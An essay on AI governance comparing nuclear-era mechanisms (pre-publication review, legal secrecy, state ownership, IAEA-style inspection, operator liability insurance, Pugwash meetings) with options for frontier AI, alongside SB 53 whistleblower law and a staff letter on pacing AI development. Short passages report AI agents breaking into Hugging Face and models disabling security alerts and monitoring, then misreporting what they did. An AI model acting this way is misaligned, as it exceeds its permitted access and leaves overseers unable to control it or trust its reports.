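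The gaps in SB 53 mostly concern who is protected and for what. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear which employees count as responsible for critical safety incidents. The category might include information security staff, or only a few members of a safety team. Contractors are not covered, although laboratories often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Unlike European law, SB 53 does not protect a whistleblower's relatives, which matters around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

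A "catastrophic risk" must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that this excludes cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. The definition therefore leaves out much of the danger that led companies to restrict their models in 2026.

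Employees must take a warning about a lawful danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not cover warnings to a newspaper, so it does not meet the last demand in "A Right to Warn". Reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general has no clear power to act if a danger breaks no law. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is less than five seconds of sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue. A lawsuit by the employee would probably worry a company more than the fine.

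In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to prove retaliation. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove, but her concerns probably did not involve the kinds of catastrophe it defines.

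The federal bill would cover many more such warnings. Sayidali and colleagues also like its ban on clauses that force employees into private arbitration before a dispute arises. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), but it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a Senate vote to begin debating the defence bill failed in July. If neither bill passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the next Congress will have to start again.

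### What came of *Pacing the Frontier*

The signers of the July 2026 statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. By the next day, 1,224 people had signed.

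Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, credits the letter's wording for this support. The organisers separated preparing to act from acting, avoided words such as "pause", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcome might be, so people could sign for different reasons. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he considers a plan better than panic. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

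The signers roughly fulfilled Held's duty to organise when the remedy is unknown. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped them organise the letter, which is help Szilard lacked in 1939. But apart from the French company Mistral, the employers listed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* are all American. The article lists no Chinese developer, much as Szilard's friends had approached nobody in Germany.

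One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". In his comparison, $k$ would be how much further improvement each improvement in AI's research ability makes possible, and progress would run away if $k$ stayed above 1. Physicists could measure the neutrons from fission within a few months of discovering it. AI researchers have no comparable measurement, and the signers wrote that the effect of automated research is hard to predict.

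Some of the work since July has been on measurement. In November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models after pretraining, the basic training on text, had improved over time. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that it urged other companies to do the same and proposed using the figures to pace development. If $L$ is a model's average error per token, its perplexity is

$$e^{L}$$

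A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A limit on how fast perplexity may fall would be simple to state but hard to enforce unless all companies tested their models on the same text. It would also miss progress from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

In early December Amodei published a second essay on pacing, which proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems improving AI. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) says Anthropic was already using a 14-day version internally. This went further than Anthropic's endorsement of the letter in July, which had committed the company to nothing. OpenAI had also endorsed the letter at once, while *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. It is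 hard to tell how much of the later change came from the letter, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only a week before it.

The government the signers had appealed to was much less receptive. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes Trump as strongly opposed to pacing frontier AI development and to any binding AI regulation. Congress showed more interest. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that more than two dozen House members formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

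Democrats won both houses in the November elections, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united party would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks protection for AI whistleblowers is one of the few measures that might get that many votes.

### Speaking before a catastrophe

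The atomic scientists had their greatest influence after Hiroshima. AI researchers are trying to persuade people before any comparable disaster, while some of their most distinguished colleagues tell the same people that none is coming. The public may not be the main obstacle, since Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast and 2% too slowly.

The physicists of 1945 also dealt with a single government, which owned the project, and most could return to universities that did not depend on building bombs. AI staff have to persuade their employers, whose shares many of them own, as well as officials in Washington, California, Brussels and Beijing. An employer that agrees with them can still say it cannot slow down until its rivals do. The atomic scientists changed the law in 1946, and the new law bound everyone in the country who worked on the bomb. The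 promise Google's staff won in 2018 covered only one company and lasted less than seven years.

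## Which nuclear-era mechanisms could work for machine learning

Google could drop its 2018 promise on weapons because nothing outside the company enforced it. Some nuclear-era mechanisms lasted longer because they relied on more than a promise, such as a few editors who saw every paper, a law, or a metal that inspectors could weigh. These mechanisms can work for machine learning only if the field has the same support or a good substitute.

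### Review before publication

Gregory Breit's committee relied on journal editors to hold back sensitive fission papers, and on recorded dates of receipt to protect the authors' credit. Machine learning has no editors with that control over publication, but it could protect credit better than Breit's committee did.

An author can put a paper through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string, typically of 256 bits, and publish only the string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the paper from the string or to write another paper that produces the same one. When the author later releases the paper, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the paper existed when the string was published. Security researchers sometimes claim discoveries this way. But the string is no evidence of the paper's quality, so it would not help a doctoral student who needs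 a job. The student would need a confidential committee to read the paper and vouch for it.

The nearest working counterpart to Breit's review also comes from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows a fixed time for repairs, often 90 days, and then publishes the finding under their own name. Some AI researchers do the same when they discover a way around a model's safeguards. They know when the delay will end, and the maker uses the time to protect people. A method that only makes models more capable has no repair to wait for, so its author would give up credit for a much less certain benefit.

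Only the finder and the maker have to agree to such a delay. Anyone can see a breach, but only once the finding is public, and a second finder can end the delay at any time. Conferences could reject papers whose authors skipped the private warning, but they could not take down a preprint. Review could therefore work throughout the field for specific dangerous findings, but it would hardly work for general ideas. Frontier laboratories could extend it to results that take a great deal of compute to obtain, since few outsiders could reproduce those.

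### Secrecy imposed by law

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it exists. Only one court has directly considered whether the government can use this rule to block publication. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland said all his information was already public. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block the article.

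Such an order is called a prior restraint because it stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), federal district judge Robert Warren accepted that a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left out of an equation the fact that neutrons from one fission can cause further fissions. Nobody noticed the omission for about a year. The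 physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the article described concepts missing from the public literature.

Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would do serious harm to press freedom, but people could put that right later. Wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear annihilation. To put this "disparity of risk" into symbols, let $p$ be the probability that publication leads to disaster, $H$ the harm from the disaster and $F$ the harm from silencing the magazine needlessly. A judge who weighs only these would stop publication when

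$$pH > (1-p)F$$

If $H$ is ten thousand times $F$, then $p$ needs to be only about one in ten thousand. On its own, this argument would let a government silence almost anyone by describing a large enough catastrophe. Warren had stronger grounds, because Congress had passed a law on exactly this kind of information and nobody doubted what hydrogen bombs do.

The judge granted the injunction, but other newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article that November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court ruled on the injunction. The Federation of American Scientists, which the atomic scientists had founded, had urged both sides to settle out of court. It also warned that other technologies, such as the recombination of DNA, might raise the same conflict.

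In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) write that a law classifying AI research could lead to prior restraints like the one in the *Progressive* case. To justify a restraint, the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They note that AI had not yet shown destructive power comparable to the bomb's. The break-ins of 2026 make it easier to argue that AI is dangerous, but they would not settle a case about a paper. A court would still ask whether publishing the particular method would cause immediate harm, and most methods matter only after someone has spent months building a model with them.

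Model weights are a better target for licensing. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and courts sided with him because programmers read source code to exchange ideas. Code that only a machine reads got less protection. Mark and Scher class weights with machine-read code because people don't study billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. They expect courts to accept a licence for releasing weights if the standards are clear, decisions come quickly, developers can appeal to a judge, and the government has to justify each refusal. Their forecast is uncertain because the Supreme Court has not decided whether software is speech.

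A licensing agency would also struggle to keep up with machine learning. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review an important draft rule. Public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days, and a final review can take up to 90. A rule can therefore take 240 days, not counting the time to write it, which is long enough for the compute behind the largest models to double. The agency would need separate approval to ask companies for standard information, a process that takes 208 days before a final review of up to 60 days. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress, which would have to create the agency's powers anyway, to exempt the agency from much of this procedure.

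Legal secrecy has an advantage over Breit's review because it does not need researchers' consent. But officials cannot easily see when people pass a method on privately, and they often avoid prosecuting leaks because a trial could reveal more secrets. A single article published abroad can also make the secret public. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, add that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that international cooperation requires. For published ideas, legal secrecy seems to do too much harm for the little protection it gives. A legal duty to guard the weights of dangerous models would be more useful, because only a few companies hold them and can guard them without stopping anybody from speaking.

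### Public ownership

The Atomic Energy Commission could own all American fissile material because the government had already paid for the factories and the military was almost the only customer. AI companies have paid for their own chips and have hundreds of millions of customers. If the US government took over their data centres, the Constitution would require it to compensate them, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

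The best-known AI counterpart is a merger of laboratories under an international body. In October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the industry might develop superintelligence, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* relays the details. In one, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the main laboratories would merge or work through a single consortium that supplied models to its member countries. In another, which he called terrible, one company would become powerful enough to shut down everybody else's chips. Altman preferred an international inspectorate.

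Hassabis took the idea from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954. CERN shows that governments can share the cost of equipment none of them wants to buy alone. But its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, and a consortium that guarded dangerous model weights could hardly publish everything. It would be more like the international authority that Acheson's consultants proposed in 1946, which was never created.

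Until 1964, the American government used a smaller form of ownership, in which companies could own reactors but not the fuel. Congress then let them own the fuel too, under licence. A government could similarly own the largest clusters of chips and rent them to laboratories, which would let it refuse a training run without buying the laboratories. In principle it wouldn't need the companies' consent, but in practice they would fight the law in Congress and the courts.

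A large undeclared data centre would be hard to hide, and a state that owned all the others could act against it. But someone could still copy a model's weights unnoticed, and a laboratory in a country outside the arrangement could continue developing AI. State ownership would also give a government sole control over AI, which some researchers fear. For now, licensing privately owned clusters looks like a better way to get most of the benefits of state ownership.

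### Inspection on the IAEA's model

The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a country because its government has agreed, usually under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In return, the treaty promises countries access to peaceful nuclear technology. The agency's accounts cover only the material that countries declare, so after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 it drew up a further agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test the surroundings for traces of nuclear material. Inspectors still cannot make a government comply. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

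OpenAI publicly proposed a similar agency for AI in May 2023. According to Inc. Russia, the version Altman presented to his staff would check and audit AI systems and track how much computing power and energy developers use. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a narrower body. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) says it would keep a register of serious incidents and set standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks. The scientists also wanted developers to test such models first on computers with no outside connection.

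The narrower proposal, a register of AI incidents, has a good nuclear precedent. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, countries adopted a convention that obliges them to report nuclear accidents that could send radiation across a border. It does not require them to give up anything they want to build. Joining an AI register would require similarly little sacrifice, but the register would depend on companies noticing and reporting their own failures. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) therefore proposes adding legal deadlines for reports, registration of frontier models, and independent audits that cover test environments as well as finished products. Auditing test environments matters because several of the 2026 break-ins began during tests.

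Critics doubt that the wider inspectorate would work. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy calls it unlikely because the spread of AI is hard to control. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others need. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Other critics in Hatz's review point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and say that AI could develop too fast for any international institution to keep up.

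The review also includes a more hopeful study of arms control by Baker, who thinks that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods early. Random checks show why this is plausible. Suppose a developer secretly uses a share $s$ of its declared chips for a forbidden training run, and an inspector checks $m$ chips chosen at random. If each check reveals what the chip is doing, the inspector finds the run with probability

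$$1 - (1 - s)^m$$

If each random check has a 1% chance of finding a violation, 300 checks would find at least one about 95% of the time. The main difficulty is that each check may expose trade secrets. Random checks also wouldn't reveal undeclared chips or a stolen model running on a few machines.

A larger difference is which countries would have to accept inspectors. The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States, Russia and China open only selected civilian sites to it. AI inspections would have to begin with the countries that lead the field, above all the United States and China. They would therefore be more like the inspections under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles and admit each other's inspectors. By then, each country could destroy the other.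 It is unclear whether American and Chinese leaders see comparable danger in AI.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a private version, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which was expected to launch by early 2027, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). The companies disagreed over whether it should test models itself or leave this to others. Inc. Russia reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, opposed such rules because they would mainly protect the current leaders from competition. This objection has some force when the leaders write the tests. Röhrlich notes that President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for the IAEA was also an attempt to legitimise nuclear technology and shape the new world order, so mixed motives need not ruin an inspectorate, though they are a reason to have outsiders on its board.

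If the United States and China agreed to inspection, they could detect large undeclared training runs and, with help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, cut off a violator's supply of chips. A small developer could get around a limit only once algorithmic progress had brought the restricted capability within its reach. Until governments agree, the most likely mechanisms are an incident register and audits of the largest companies.

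### How clear the nuclear lines were

Inspectors need to know what counts as a violation. Röhrlich argues that even for nuclear technology, governments negotiated the line between safe and dangerous uses. This responds to a common objection to the nuclear comparison, that the nuclear line was clear whereas the same AI model can help a hospital or an attacker.

Uranium enrichment is a good test of her reply. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while bomb-makers prefer about 90%. The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched from 20% upwards. To see what happens at 20%, one can calculate the separative work, a standard measure of the effort an enrichment plant puts in. If the plant turns $F$ kilograms of feed into $P$ kilograms of product and $T$ kilograms of waste, with shares of uranium-235 $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_T$, the work is

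$$W = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

A plant that starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste must do about 193 units of work to produce a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%. The table shows how much of that work the plant has done at each stage.

| Uranium-235 in the product | Typical use | Share of the work towards 90% |
|---|---|---|
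| 4% | Power reactors | 66% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 90% |
| 90% | Bombs | 100% |

Uranium does not change abruptly at 20% enrichment, and a country that stops at reactor fuel has already done two-thirds of the enrichment work for a bomb. Negotiators have chosen other limits when it suited them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% and capped the stockpile. Röhrlich is therefore right that the clarity came from agreement. As she also says, governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

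AI companies are now proposing lines of their own. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits that developers could pass only after putting safeguards in place. According to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI*, the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, and all the limits could move as safeguards improve. Such limits are needed. Huxiu reports that in October two of OpenAI's models wrongly switched off security alerts and monitoring while helping to repair systems, then gave accounts that did not match their actions.

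But one difference remains after Röhrlich's reply. Uranium enriched to 20% is as close to bomb material today as it was in 1970, so inspectors can keep using the same threshold. A compute threshold covers less of the danger each year as methods improve, and developers could learn to do well on a test of monitoring without monitoring any better. An AI agreement would therefore need a standing body to revise its thresholds and tests, and the parties could dispute each revision.

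Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually. This difference may make an AI agreement easier to keep. A country's first secret bomb changes its position overnight, so nuclear inspectors must catch nearly every violation. If one party slightly exceeds an AI limit, the others probably have time to respond. That would no longer be true if a small lead let an AI system improve itself rapidly, the case that most worries supporters of an inspectorate.

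### Liability channelled to the operator

In the 1950s American companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what they could owe. An operator of a large reactor had to buy as much insurance as private insurers would sell, which was then $60 million, and the government promised another $500 million. Victims of one accident could claim at most the total, $560 million. The operator's cover paid even if a supplier had delivered a faulty part, so victims did not have to work out whom to sue. This is called channelling liability to the operator.

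Congress changed the scheme in 1975. If an accident costs more than the private insurance covers, every reactor operator must now contribute up to a fixed sum per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the cap as the maximum insurance available to the industry, which fits this later version better than the original. It calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of AI disasters are less clear.

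*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar scheme for "Critical AI Occurrences", events in which an AI model causes a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the model's developer would be liable, even if it had not been careless, and the law would cap the amount. Developers would have to carry insurance. A legislature could define these events by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the kind of weapon involved or the damage to essential services.

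Insurance matters because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $c$ and reduces the probability of a disaster by $\Delta p$. If the disaster would do harm $H$, society gains from the precaution when $c < \Delta p \, H$. A company that can pay at most $A$ has a financial reason to take it only when

$$c < \Delta p \, \min(H, A)$$

If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, society should be willing to spend up to $1 billion on a precaution that makes it less likely by a tenth of a percentage point. A company with $131 billion, the amount Anthropic had on hand in October 2026, has reason to spend only $131 million, because it can lose no more than what it has. If the company had to carry $200 billion of insurance, and the insurer lowered the premium to reflect the precaution, it would have reason to spend $200 million.

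Trout thinks a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to do less rather than make them more careful. People who want AI to slow down might count that as a benefit. He also argues that the most successful developers are probably those who most underestimate the risk, and that a premium would show them someone else's estimate before anything went wrong.

His strongest evidence is how the nuclear industry's own institutions behaved. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers harm to the public, sends engineers to inspect plants. A second insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Operators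 had good reason to accept this oversight, because they would all lose money and public trust if any plant had an accident.

Frontier laboratories could come to depend on each other in the same way, but the sums are a problem. If five laboratories had to cover $200 billion, each would owe $40 billion, compared with less than $200 million per reactor in the nuclear pool. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention, which covers much of Europe, provides for at least €1.5 billion in all, with €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from other governments. Governments would therefore have to back AI insurance. Trout accepts this and does not claim that insurance could replace regulation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

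A legislature could impose the scheme without the developers' agreement, and a regulator could refuse to let an uninsured company operate. Radiation can usually be traced to a plant, but victims of a cyberattack may not know which model carried it out. An open-weight developer also cannot recall a model that a stranger has altered. Holding the developer liable would be harsh, but would give it a reason to consider that risk before release. A foreign developer with no assets in the country could avoid paying, though everyone else who was liable would still have to pay. Insurance suits frontier laboratories well for disasters after which courts still function and money still has value.

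### Scientists who meet across borders

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos, helped organise the meeting, and the Pugwash Conferences have continued ever since. Participants come as private individuals, so nobody takes their words as an official offer and they can speak more freely than diplomats.

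The talks on banning nuclear tests show how this could help. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the Soviet Union because an underground test could look like an earthquake on monitoring instruments, and the Soviet government suspected that the inspectors would spy. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed placing sealed automatic earthquake detectors on each other's territory. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. The proposal narrowed the dispute, but the two governments still could not agree on how many visits to allow, and the treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal.

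Soviet participants needed their government's approval to attend. This limited what they could say, but also made officials in Moscow likely to listen to them when they returned. The AI counterpart is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023 and later met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Leading participants include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on several "red lines", including that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own.

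These lines show that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on a good deal. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, coming at least close to the line on cyberattacks, nobody at the Dialogues had the power to respond. Companies also own much of the knowledge needed to make the lines precise, and their staff cannot discuss it freely. Pugwash had a similar problem with military secrets. Hatz cites Ding's research on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with rivals, which found that sharing complex technologies requires close cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks revealing something sensitive. AI scientists could probably share general methods for monitoring models, but would find it much harder to show how those methods perform on an unreleased model.

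Such meetings need only a few dozen willing people whose governments let them travel. If some scientists stay away, those who attend can still learn from each other. The meetings impose few obligations and have no enforcer, so they are easy to start but cannot directly restrain anyone. They are still worth having because governments that decide to negotiate will need people on both sides who already understand the technical problem.

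### The field and the few

Only the private warning about dangerous findings and the international meetings suit machine learning as a whole. They require almost nothing from a doctoral student with one computer, and they still do some good even if many people ignore them. Incident reporting could spread almost as widely. August describes a university whose chatbot, meant for general questions, had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it but kept no official record, so nobody else could learn from the mistake, although a short report would not have been much of a burden.

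The more demanding mechanisms need an organisation that has money and staff and depends on something an authority can withhold. Frontier laboratories could carry insurance, admit inspectors and guard their weights under licence. Chip makers could record where their products go and stop supplying customers who refuse inspection, which gives them more power over a violator than any professional society has. Applying the same duties to everyone who trains a model would drive out small developers and confirm Meta's and Nvidia's fears that such rules protect the leading companies. Companies just behind the frontier that release their weights are a harder case, because they may be unable to afford a large insurance premium but can still put a powerful model beyond anyone's control.

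| Mechanism | Nearest AI counterpart | Who it could cover | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Private warning before publishing a flaw | The whole field | Works for specific dangerous findings, but not for general ideas |
| Secrecy imposed by law | Licences and security rules for model weights | Frontier laboratories | Possible for weights; banning papers would probably fail in US courts and stop at the border |
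| Public ownership | A merged international laboratory, or state-owned clusters | Frontier laboratories and the largest data centres | Unlikely; licensing private clusters is more practical |
| International inspection | Chip accounting, audits and an incident register | Frontier laboratories and chip makers; simple incident reports from others | The register could start soon; inspecting training needs American and Chinese consent |
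| Liability channelled to the operator | Compulsory insurance for developers | Frontier laboratories | Promising in one country if the government backs the largest losses |
| Meetings across rival states | International Dialogues on AI Safety | The whole field, especially if laboratory staff attend | Already works as preparation for agreements, but restrains nobody |
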